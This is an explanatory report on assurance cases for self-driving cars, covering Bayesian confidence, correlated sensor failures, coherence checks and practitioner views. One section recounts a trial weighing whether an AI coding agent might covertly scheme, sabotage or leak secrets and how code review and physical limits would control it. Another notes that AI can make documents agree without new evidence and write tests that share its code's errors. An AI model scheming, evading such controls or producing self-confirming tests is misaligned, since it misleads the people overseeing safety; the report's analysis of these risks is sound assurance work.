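A related method replaces the assumed 50% with a claim that the developer has to support. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the argument into a sufficiency claim, about what happens when the assumptions hold, and a resilience claim, about what happens when they fail. The probability of a safe outcome is then

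*P*(safe) = *P*(assumptions hold) × *P*(safe if they hold) + *P*(assumptions fail) × *P*(safe if they fail).

Suppose the fog stays within the braking car's limits in 99% of encounters, the detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians in such fog, and in thicker fog the car's visibility sensor detects this and the car stops driving itself 90% of the time. The car then handles 99.4% of encounters safely. Multiplying only the first two figures gives 98.5%, because this leaves out the encounters in which the sensor detects thicker fog and the car stops driving itself. Herd and colleagues do the same calculation with opinions instead of single probabilities, so the result also has a range.

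Engineers can repeat such calculations after the car goes on sale. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the same logic to revise confidence in an argument while the system operates.

### Propagating component failures through a system model

BMW's first Level 3 system lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system's developers estimated its overall risk from data about its parts. The paper illustrates the method with simplified numbers.

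In one example, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to brake for it. The rate of serious injuries is

scenarios per hour × *P*(system fails to brake) × *P*(collision) × *P*(injury).

The scenario occurs once every 50 hours. A failure to brake always causes a collision, and one collision in ten causes an injury of the relevant severity. If the developers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ such injuries per hour, the system may fail in at most

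10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of cases, or one in 2 million. To show this by testing the whole system, they would need about 2 million encounters without a failure.

The design therefore has three channels, based on camera, lidar and radar, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of them request it. A single faulty sensor can neither prevent a necessary stop nor cause an unnecessary one. If the channels fail independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the vote fails to trigger braking with probability

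*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

A second example shows how much data this saves. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues start from a prior that treats every failure probability as equally plausible, so the estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. A less favourable prior would give higher estimates. A Bayesian network combines the three estimates into a failure probability for the vote of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Engineers who tested the system as a black box would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as much data.

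The reduction in the number of encounters needed grows as the target gets stricter. By the same formulas, about 2,450 encounters without a miss by any channel would be enough for the target of one in 2 million, a reduction by a factor of about 800. But Werling and colleagues call the channels only "(mostly) independent", and the whole reduction depends on how close to independent they are.

### When the channels fail together

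Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the vote fails in about three encounters in a million (3 × 0.001²). Now suppose a small share of each channel's failures has a cause that disables all three channels at once.

| Share of failures common to all channels | The vote fails in | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000003 of encounters | 330 times |
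| 0.1% | 0.000004 | 250 times |
| 1% | 0.000013 | 77 times |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 10 times |

At 1%, common causes already account for more than three quarters of the system's failures. Improving the individual sensors would then help very little unless it also reduced the common causes.

The vote can fail much more often than it would if the channels were fully independent, even when no common cause disables all of them. Suppose that each channel misses 0.05% of pedestrians in clear weather and 2.5% in fog, and that 2% of encounters happen in fog. Each channel's average miss rate is still about 0.1%, and the channels fail independently within each kind of weather. But because fog makes all three less reliable at the same time, the vote fails in 0.0038% of encounters, about 13 times the figure for full independence.

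Developers can correct this error by adding weather to the Bayesian network as a common cause of all three failures. They can also split the scenario into a clear one and a foggy one, which Werling and colleagues suggest for cases where several probabilities depend on the same variable. The problem also affects the rest of the risk chain. In the braking case, the detector misses a pedestrian altogether in one clear encounter out of 100,000 and in one foggy encounter out of 1,000. Suppose a missed pedestrian fails to jump out of the way 10% of the time in clear weather but 90% in fog. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average chance of not jumping out of the way gives 3.5 collisions per million encounters. Calculating the collision rate for each kind of weather before averaging gives 19.

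The correction works only for common causes that someone has identified. Betschinske and colleagues describe an alternative from Berk and others, a beta-binomial model that allows for dependent errors without naming their cause. It lets the failure probability vary from one encounter to the next, by the same amount for every channel, but engineers still have to find a value for the correlation between channels. In the example above, a correlation of just 0.01 would make the vote fail about eleven times as often as it would if the channels were fully independent.

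Measuring the share of failures common to all channels takes a lot of data. If 1% of failures are common, a common failure happens once in 100,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that it happens no more often than that, engineers need about 300,000 encounters without one. They would have to test the whole system, which the redundant design was supposed to make unnecessary. The 1,000 encounters in the BMW example are too few, since even if 10% of failures were common, a test of that size would have a 90% chance of containing no common failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* concludes that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem, because correlated subsystems reduce the amount of data needed much less than independent ones do.

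Most of the case for independence must therefore come from engineering knowledge. Radar does not need light, for instance, so darkness should not affect it the way it affects a camera. Developers can strengthen the argument by training the channels on different data and by listing everything they share, such as the central braking system that all three channels rely on in the BMW example. The list will never be complete, but an assessor can check it more easily than a bare statement that the sensors are independent.

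### A second line of argument

If the manufacturer supports the recall claim with both a test on stored images and a track trial, the other may still support the claim when one contains a mistake. This redundancy helps less the more often both would support the claim if it were false.

Suppose an assessor is undecided about whether the detector is good enough. A good detector passes every check, and a poor one passes each check one time in ten. If the checks are independent, the assessor's confidence that the detector is good rises quickly with each pass. The last column includes a 5% chance that all the checks share a flaw that would let any detector pass.

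| Checks passed | Belief that the detector is good, with independent checks | Belief with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Any larger number | approaches 100% | still about 95% |

In the last column, the second check is still worth having, but the third adds less than one percentage point. The assessor learns almost nothing from any further pass, because a poor detector that benefited from the flaw would also pass.

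The labels could contain such a flaw. The recall test leaves out anyone the labellers could not see in the fog, and so would a simulator that engineers had tuned to reproduce the test's results. The manufacturer would then have results from two teams that both depend on the same labels. The track trial uses positioning receivers, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

A weaker check with different assumptions can therefore raise belief more than a stronger one with the same assumptions. Suppose the track trial is crude, so a poor detector passes it 30% of the time, but the trial cannot share the flaw. If the detector passes one of the original checks and then the trial, belief rises to 95.8%, which is higher than any number of further checks of the original kind could raise it.

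A developer of a general-purpose model might argue both that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and that its safeguards would prevent one. These arguments are not independent if both rely on the same evaluators having thought of the methods a criminal would use.

Subjective logic has fusion operators for combining evidence that strengthens a claim, but Herd and Burton leave these operators for later work. Analysts who use them will have to judge again whether the pieces of evidence are independent, because an operator that adds up the observations from two tests would count an image twice if both tests used it.

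### Dividing a claim adds no second line

Assessors can easily mistake a long list of sub-claims for several lines of argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic way to produce such a list. The researchers, from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving software company Wayve, base their framework on Assurance 2.0, which they think lacks a standard way to ensure that a case covers all the relevant arguments.

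The framework divides a claim in three steps.

1. It separates development into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
2. It divides each phase according to its own development lifecycle.
3. It examines each part under six headings from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment.

For the braking car's recall test, the headings might prompt questions about the labellers' training, the test vehicle's camera, the test procedure, the images, the rule for counting a miss, and the fog. The developers record claims, evidence and defeaters in spreadsheets, and software can later draw the diagrams from them.

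This should help a team notice that it has no evidence about, say, the camera. But the top claim is true only if all its parts are true, so dividing it does not make it more probable. There would be at least 18 sub-claims, one for each heading in each phase. If they were independent and an assessor were 99% confident in each, confidence that all 18 were true would be about 83%.

A detailed case with such a low figure is no worse than a short one, because the doubts existed before anyone divided the claim and the short case doesn't show them. Still, a manufacturer that reports more sub-claims as a sign of greater confidence has misunderstood what they do. An assessor with two lines of argument could also use the six headings to find shared assumptions, by checking whether both lines used the same people, measuring equipment or weather data.

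Chen and colleagues describe measuring confidence and handling remaining doubts as unsolved problems in Assurance 2.0. Their framework organises the evidence, but an assessor still has to weigh it.

### How practitioners gain confidence

Few people who write assurance cases use calculations like these. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who had worked on real cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on automotive cases, and others came from fields such as defence, aviation and rail.

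| Method | Practitioners who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent experts | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Quantitative methods, on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively. They doubted that the results were trustworthy, and some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others did not know how to choose the inputs or defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Ten practitioners said the results were hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether a rise in confidence from 82% to 87% is enough to release the car.

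The workload can also be prohibitive. One method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a forerunner of subjective logic, requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. An industrial case with 500 elements would therefore need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers, most of which would be matters of opinion.

The interviews are better evidence about what people do than about whether quantitative methods work. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and 19 people cannot represent the whole profession. Eleven of the 13 critics had heard of quantitative methods but never used them on a real system. Of the two participants who had used such a method, one was positive and the other gave no clear opinion. The unfavourable result is unlikely to reflect the interviewers' preferences, since Diemert has published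 quantitative methods himself.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway provide better evidence against these methods. According to a summary by Diemert and colleagues, they tried to reproduce the published examples of several methods, mostly without success, and found some of the results implausible. Even a clear example can contain an error that few readers would catch. In Herd and Burton's traffic-sign calculation, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.004 for the model's calibration, but the printed value is 0.0002. This error changes the final range by less than a percentage point, but a larger one might go unnoticed in a case with 2,000 inputs.

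The methods practitioners prefer also have problems. One participant thought that colleagues relied on peer review more than they should. Another recalled that looking for defeaters had revealed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. But participants also pointed out that the search for defeaters has no natural end, so a team never knows whether it has looked long enough.

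Only six of the 19 said they used the results of confidence assessments to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 said they used them to communicate with managers, customers and others. A calculation that shows which doubt matters most could help with this communication even if nobody trusted its final percentage.

### Thin evidence that safety cases work

A method for combining evidence can only be as useful as the safety case it supports. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that the evidence for the value of safety cases as a whole is poor. All three work at the University of York, whose researchers helped develop the concepts behind safety cases in the 1990s, so the criticism comes from people with an interest in the success of safety cases.

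The main review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. Reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much for useful comparison. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manufacturer will develop the same car both with and without a safety case to see which version is safer.

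Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that other safety activities have equally little evidence behind them, because accidents are rare and have many causes, so they do not conclude that safety cases fail. It is therefore more useful to compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, such as stricter technical standards. They want researchers to propose rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' work, including unfavourable ones, and to observe real projects to see which fits.

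Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that a safety case may work by making engineers understand their system better. If so, the manual work that researchers often treat as a weakness is useful, and software that combined the evidence automatically could remove much of the benefit. For example, an engineer who has to explain why fog would not blind the camera and the lidar together may discover that it would. An engineer who only enters a correlation of zero into the software could miss this and would get a reassuring number for the same design.

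## Checking that the artefacts agree with one another

Any calculation that combines artefacts assumes that they describe the same car in the same conditions. Assessors therefore check a safety case for coherence, which requires its parts to agree in meaning, assumptions and conclusions, and the whole case to agree with outside knowledge. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of coherence and suggests questions that reviewers can use to find defeaters.

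| Where the parts should agree | What an assessor asks | A failure in the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| Within the argument | Do the evidence and sub-claims still support the claim after someone has challenged them? | The claim needs detection at 30 metres, but the test report counts detections at any distance |
| Across the whole case | Does the evidence for one part contradict or weaken another? | The recall test assumes a clean lens, but the maintenance plan allows a month between cleanings |
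| In the meaning of terms | Have the authors defined their terms, and does everyone use them in the same way? | Image labellers call any haze "fog", but the weather records do not |
| With outside knowledge | Does the case agree with other cases and sources, and explain any differences? | The case claims a shorter stopping distance than similar cars achieve |

Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the written narrative matches the technical argument and whether specialists in different roles understand the case in compatible ways.

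### Three meanings of "heavy rain"

Suppose the manufacturer extends the braking car's ODD to include rain. Three teams each write a sentence about it.

- The ODD description allows the car to drive in rain, except heavy rain. Its authors define heavy rain as more than 10 mm per hour.
- The simulation report states that the car passed in all conditions up to heavy rain. The simulator's "heavy rain" setting is 6 mm per hour.
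- The specification of the runtime monitor states that the car stops driving itself in heavy rain. Its programmers set the threshold at 15 mm per hour.

The three sentences seem to fit together perfectly, but the numbers do not.

| Rainfall, mm per hour | Does the ODD allow it? | Is there simulation evidence? | Does the car keep driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
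| 10 to 15 | No | No | Yes |
| Over 15 | No | No | No |

The car drives in rainfall between 6 and 15 mm per hour without evidence that it is safe to do so. The safety case includes an unsupported safety claim for 6 to 10 mm per hour and no claim for 10 to 15.

If 0.8% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in this range, and one in 2,000 of those ends in a collision, the range adds 4 collisions per million encounters overall, which is the entire limit for the foggy town. The simulation report could not reveal the problem, because none of its runs fall in the range.

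The manufacturer could lower both the ODD limit and the monitor's threshold to 6 mm per hour. If the rain sensor can read up to 20% low, the monitor would have to act at a reading of 4.8 mm per hour. Alternatively, engineers could extend the simulations to 10 mm per hour, once they had compared the simulator's rain with real rain of that intensity. The monitor would then have to act at a reading of 8 mm per hour.

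Even the same number can mean different things in different artefacts. A shower that drops 8 mm in ten minutes and then stops counts as 8 mm per hour in hourly weather records, but a sensor that averages over one minute would read 48 mm per hour. The teams therefore need to agree on the averaging period and the measuring instrument too. Assessors can find such conflicts by checking each artefact's text, configuration files and test logs, and listing the value it uses for every important term.

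### The Understanding Basis

An Understanding Basis is a structured justification that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. Bloomfield proposed it in *Understanding* (2026) because he worried that automation and time pressure let teams produce safety documents that nobody properly understands. The idea draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes understanding as a fabric of mutually supporting commitments. Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, developed the proposal into a provisional method based on Assurance 2.0. Developers start from a safety case and have to justify four things.

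- *Internal coherence.* The argument is logically valid, withstands attempts to defeat it and treats the remaining doubts consistently.
- *Tethering.* Evidence connects the argument to the world. One of Elgin's examples is a fabric swatch in a catalogue, which represents a colour by having that colour. A trial in real fog is evidence in this way, whereas a simulated trial is evidence only if the simulated fog shares the properties that affect the detector.
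- *Simplifications that are "true enough".* The models and idealisations in the case are accurate enough for the decision.
- *External coherence.* The developers have compared the case with outside sources and explained any surprising differences.

An account must be tethered to the world because a false account can still be consistent. Bloomfield calls a coherent account without this connection "a delusion", and adds that raw data without a coherent account provides no understanding.

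The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which sets out what they understand themselves, what they accept from others and why, and what they do not understand. A gap in understanding is acceptable if the decision does not depend on it. The decision-maker should also be able to predict how the assurance case would change if, for example, the rain sensor read 20% low.

### When a simplification is true enough

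Every safety case contains statements that its writers know to be inaccurate. For example, the formula for the braking car's stopping distance assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. At 50 km/h it gives 26.2 metres. If the force builds up steadily over 0.3 seconds, the car needs another 2.1 metres, or 28.3 in total.

As with errors in a simulator, whether the formula is accurate enough depends on the margin. The car still stops in time for a pedestrian detected at 30 metres, so the formula is accurate enough for that claim, but not for a claim about detection at 28 metres.

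Assessors can judge a simplification by estimating the largest error it could plausibly introduce in the dangerous direction and comparing that error with the margin. They also have to consider the combined effect of simplifications. The formula assumes a level road, but on a 5% downhill slope the car needs about 2.1 metres more to stop. Either error alone fits within the margin of 3.8 metres, but together they bring the stopping distance to 30.4 metres, which is too long.

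Elgin calls simplifications that improve understanding "felicitous falsehoods". Barrett and colleagues distinguish them from useful assumptions, which authors accept for the sake of analysis whether or not they are true. The braking formula is a felicitous falsehood because it makes clear that braking distance grows with the square of speed. A useful assumption might be that owners replace worn tyres on time.

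A simplification that cannot be justified in either way becomes a defeater. One example is the braking case's original assumption that nobody steps out less than 30 metres ahead.

### A trial with a fictional robotics company

Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a 12-week exercise. A team of four, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, played both the domain experts who write the Understanding Basis and the decision-maker who relies on it. A team leader and the method's developer supported them.

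Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product software. The team had to consider whether the agent might covertly pursue its own aims and cause harm, which AI researchers call scheming.

The team began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model lacks the abilities needed for harmful scheming. That argument relied partly on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. It also concerned "severe harm", which its reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team therefore expanded the system to include code review and physical limits on the robots, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund further work on these controls.

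When the team checked its own case for coherence, it found several problems.

- The case still used the inability argument as support, although it described the same argument elsewhere as flawed. The team plans to remove it.
- The new decision was about investment, but nobody had compared the cost of the controls and further evidence with the expected gain in productivity. Nor had anyone assessed the disruption if safety mechanisms stopped the robots unnecessarily.
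- Two terms in the inherited argument, "stealth" and "basic situational awareness", still lacked adequate definitions.

Problems of the first two kinds are probably common in real projects. Teams are reluctant to delete an argument that seems to help, and a reader may count it as an extra line of support. When managers change a decision, documents written for the old one can stay in the file and make the new decision look better supported than it is.

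The draft contains at least two inconsistencies that the coherence review does not list. First, the draft allows a total probability of 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming and divides this harm between faults in product code and direct actions on company systems. The claim about product code uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct actions, though the draft acknowledges that the team has not yet set the allocations. Second, the top claim covers harm "over the next 3 months", but the definition of unacceptable harm counts losses over the lifetime of the products, so it is unclear whether an injury in a robot's second year would count.

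Comparing the case with outside knowledge was more productive. The team used guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on employees who harm their own organisation. Both the guidance and the case treated sabotage as important, but the case said little about leaks of commercial secrets and did not consider whether the agent might influence staff. Barrett and colleagues rate this search for external coherence among the most valuable additions to current practice.

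The team also tested four simplifications from the inherited argument, including one that treated an AI agent's ability to hide its actions as equivalent to a person's. Three became defeaters, and a change to the case had already made the fourth irrelevant. None qualified as true enough, so the trial shows how the method can be used to reject a simplification but gives no example of accepting one.

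Much of the method remains untested. The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. The team had no evidence on the new controls, so it could not assess their tethering, and it did not analyse residual risk or confidence. The trial had no comparison group using ordinary methods. The trial is reasonable evidence that a team can apply the method and find problems with it, but not that the method leads to better decisions.

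### When agreement is misleading

Suppose an assessor points out the conflicting definitions of heavy rain, and the manufacturer edits all three documents to give a limit of 10 mm per hour. If it changes nothing else, there are still no simulations above 6 mm per hour and the monitor still acts at 15 mm per hour. The edits make the case more coherent and harder to criticise without making the car any safer.

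Barrett and colleagues use the term pathological coherence for artefacts that agree only because authors have left out awkward facts, smoothed over disagreements or narrowed the system boundary until the remaining parts fit. Artefacts can also agree because they share a source, as when a recall test and a simulator both depend on the same faulty labels.

AI-generated documents increase the risk because a language model can rewrite hundreds of pages to be consistent without anyone running a new test. A coding agent may also write both a program and its tests. If it misunderstands the requirement, the program can pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding. In the RobotCorp case, material written by the agent therefore counts as evidence only if someone establishes the same point independently.

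Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed for NASA 14 works on AI-written safety cases and concluded that none had demonstrated efficacy. Some researchers had models reproduce small academic examples that might already have been in the models' training data. Models have improved considerably since then, but Graydon and Lehman were mainly concerned about human performance. Supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and researchers do not know how well people do it.

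Software may help to identify which documents need closer inspection. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish human-written cases from cases generated by GPT-4o, an older model. It achieved an F1 score of about 0.94, a measure that combines precision and recall. However, the collection has only 46 human-written cases, and 39 of them come from one drone dataset, so the network may partly have learned to recognise that dataset. Ikhwantri and Marijan present it as a check on who or what wrote a case, not on whether the argument is valid. Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a case doesn't establish whether it is sound or pathologically coherent.

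Assessors therefore have to investigate why the artefacts agree. In Elgin's account of confabulation, as Bloomfield summarises it, confabulators make their beliefs about a subject fit together by ignoring what they know about how such beliefs should be justified. An engineer might similarly report consistent test results while knowing that a colleague had deleted the failed runs. Asking how the team produced the results is more likely to expose this than rereading the report.

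Several checks could help.

- Assessors can trace matching numbers to their origins, which may turn out to be a single spreadsheet.
- They can compare the version history with the test logs. A changed limit without a new test or software change suggests that someone edited the documents to match.
- They can ask for failed tests, abandoned arguments and dissenting opinions. A large project with none of these has probably lost or suppressed some.
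- They can ask the authors to defend the case without AI assistance, as Bloomfield suggests. An author who cannot explain why the rain limit is 10 mm per hour may simply have copied it.

Bloomfield also suggests giving reviewers plausible but flawed AI output to see whether they notice. The same idea can roughly measure how much a review misses. Suppose an assessor plants ten contradictions in a copy of the case, and the reviewers find four of them along with six real ones. If the planted contradictions are as hard to find as the real ones, the case contains about 15 real ones, and the reviewers have missed about nine.

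### What automated checks can catch

Software can find many contradictions if people express the case in a form it can process. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) record each statement in an Assurance 2.0 case as an object with a property in an environment. A logic program then applies rules to these records, which might forbid describing the same component as both safe and hazardous, or require every safety assessment to be complete. In their drone example, the software reported that the case did not show that the security assessment was complete.

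The results depend on the vocabulary and rules that people supply. If all three rain documents use the label "heavy rain", the software treats it as the same condition in each. It can detect a conflict between their numerical limits only if someone also enters those limits and writes a rule to compare them. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but this feedback does not show how many errors the software misses.

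Other tools connect the case directly to engineering files. In the method presented in *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), each item of evidence can point to a file and include a small program that checks it. The paper applies the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle.

| Linked artefact | What the software checks | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of component failures | A hardware safety measure exceeds 90% | Whether the failure data are correct |
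| Model of the controller | The vehicle enters a cautious mode near obstacles | Whether the chosen distances are safe |
| Proof that the controller cannot deadlock | The proof still works after a change | Whether the real controller matches the model |
| Sensor readings, every 50 milliseconds | The values lie within their permitted ranges | Whether a plausible reading is true |

These checks are most useful after a change. If an engineer deletes the rule that slows the vehicle near an obstacle, the software can immediately flag the claim that depended on it. But a sensor stuck at 20 metres would pass, because 20 metres is within the permitted range.

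The spreadsheet shows how a correct calculation can support a false conclusion. Its hardware measure is the share of the safety-related failure rate that safety mechanisms catch or that cannot directly defeat a safety goal. The published figures give 93.4%, which passes. But this depends on error correction catching 99% of the relevant memory failures in a microcontroller, as entered in the spreadsheet. If it really catches only 90%, the measure falls to 86.4%, but the software would still report a pass because it uses the 99% entry.

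The checking program can also contain errors. Wei and colleagues write that one rule checks controller transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed code checks t4, t6 and t7. They also compared development times, with one engineer using each approach. For one subsystem, the engineer using their tool took 87 minutes, compared with 262 with other modelling tools and 505 by hand, although the manual figure omits the last two steps. The comparison did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

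Some tools update the argument itself, such as the plugin described in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which regenerates the argument whenever specifications or verification results change. This keeps the documents up to date with the system, but engineers may miss that a claim now rests on a different reason. Having someone approve a list of changed claims would reduce that risk. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes that many existing frameworks focus on the structure, consistency and evolution of a case rather than on producing its evidence.

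For the rain example, the manufacturer could write a rule that

monitor threshold ≤ ODD limit ≤ highest rainfall with simulation evidence.

The original values of 15, 10 and 6 violate both inequalities, so the software would find the gap immediately. If the manufacturer lowers the first two values to 6, the three values satisfy the rule, ignoring any allowance for sensor error.

All three limits might still depend on the same braking figure. Suppose the teams chose them on the assumption that the car can decelerate at 5 m/s² on any wet road, but standing water at 6 mm per hour reduces this to 4 m/s². The car would then need 31 metres to stop for a pedestrian detected 30 metres away. A brake trial in heavy enough rain could reveal this error, which no comparison of the three limits would show.

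## Checking that estimates err on the safe side

Artefacts can agree and still all understate the risk, for example when several teams rely on the same optimistic braking figure. Engineers guard against this by being pessimistic where they are unsure. An estimate or assumption is conservative if any error in it overstates the risk. This is hard to check because the same number can be pessimistic for one claim and optimistic for another.

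Engineers call assumptions, bounds and decisions "conservative", and each needs its own check. An assumption is an input, such as a low figure for the grip of a wet road. A bound is an output, such as an upper limit on a collision rate or a lower limit on recall from subjective logic. A decision is an action, such as delaying the sale of a self-driving car. A pessimistic bound is not conservative if it depends on an optimistic assumption about fog. Delaying the car is not cautious if human drivers crash more often in the meantime than the car would have.

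Assuming weak brakes, for example, is conservative for the claim that a car stops before it reaches a pedestrian. But the same assumption understates the risk of a rear-end collision, because a car that brakes gently gives the driver behind more time to react.

Setting the car's radar guard involves a similar conflict. Suppose engineers make the guard brake earlier, on weaker radar signals. Collisions with pedestrians fall from 0.20 to 0.15 per million km, but needless emergency stops rise from 20 to 100. If one needless stop in a hundred causes a rear-end collision, those collisions rise from 0.2 to 1.0 per million km. The change prevents 0.05 pedestrian collisions and adds 0.8 rear-end collisions per million km, so it reduces total harm only if hitting a pedestrian is more than 16 times as harmful as a rear-end collision. A manufacturer that counted only pedestrian collisions would call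 the change conservative even if it increased total harm.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the tests. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution. They may have good reasons to be 90% confident that the guard makes a wrong decision at most once in 10,000 encounters, but no reason to prefer any particular shape for the distribution above or below that rate. When tests produce few failures or none, the choice of shape can largely determine the estimate.

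Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and CBI gives the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could produce.

Let *x* be the unknown probability that the guard decides wrongly in an encounter. If *x* is constant and encounters are independent, the guard gets *n* encounters right in a row with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The assessor has prior confidence *a* that *x* is at most *e*, the developers' goal. The safety case needs the weaker claim that *x* is at most *b*. The least favourable prior follows in three steps.

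1. The probability *a* must lie somewhere between 0 and *e*. A flawless run is least likely at *e*, so placing all of *a* there makes the run support the claim as little as possible.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − *a*, lies above *e*. Any part of it between *e* and *b* would count in favour of the claim, so all of it goes above *b*.
3. Among the values above *b*, those closest to *b* make a flawless run most likely. The remaining probability therefore goes just above *b*, where the run does least to rule it out.

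Bayes' rule then gives the least confidence that *x* is at most *b* after *n* successes:

*a*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

With *e* = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.001, the number of successes needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on *a*.

| Prior confidence *a* that the guard meets its goal | Successes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

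The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 2,995 tests. CBI therefore requires less testing than the classical method when the assessor has good grounds for confidence, and more when the grounds are weak. The comparison is rough, because the classical 95% confidence level is not a degree of belief that this guard is good.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used the method to calculate how far automated cars must drive without a death to support the claim that they are as safe as American drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical method requires 275 million.

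No amount of flawless testing can support a claim stricter than the goal *e*, because the assessor has stated no belief about smaller values. Supporting a claim only slightly weaker than the goal requires many tests. If the guard's goal were 0.0009 instead of 0.0001, the same claim would need about 7,500 successes instead of 830.

### What justifies the prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to meet their goals. Suppose the manufacturer has verified 20 earlier guards with the same methods, and long service has shown that 18 were good enough. That suggests a prior confidence of 90%, but with only 20 guards, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 68% to 99%. With a prior confidence of 68%, the new guard needs about 2,400 successes instead of 830.

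Such a record is easier to obtain for a simple radar guard than for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect strong priors to come mainly from safety subsystems that engineers can verify with conventional methods. Simulated tests can also raise the prior, but the assessor must not count those tests again among the *n* successes.

Without such a record, the assessor has to rely on expert judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal elicitation, in which experts consider possible outcomes and say how much each would surprise them. American nuclear risk assessments have used such procedures. Formal elicitation makes a judgement easier to examine but does not establish a correct value of *a*, so assessors should repeat the calculation with every value they could defend.

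The prior also has to allow for errors in the safety argument itself. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which costly assessments before operation proved badly wrong. An assessor who finds no fault in an argument still has to ask how often arguments of that quality fail.

When the car is retrained or moved to another city, Zhao and colleagues add a second belief to the model, the assessor's confidence that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the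 assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only a comparison for the new one. At 80%, a manufacturer that could justify the original 90% belief directly for the new version would do better to start again.

### A prior that is worst for only one question

Zhao and colleagues show that finding the worst prior once and using it for every calculation can make the results optimistic, because no single prior is the worst for every question.

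After only 100 successes, with the same 90% prior confidence as before, the worst prior for the radar guard depends on what the assessor wants to know. One assessor wants to know how confident to be that *x* is at most 0.001. The worst prior for that question places the remaining 10% of belief just above 0.001. Another wants the expected value of *x*, which is the probability that the guard gets the next encounter wrong. The worst prior then places that 10% at about 0.01, where the guard would be much worse but could still plausibly have handled 100 encounters correctly.

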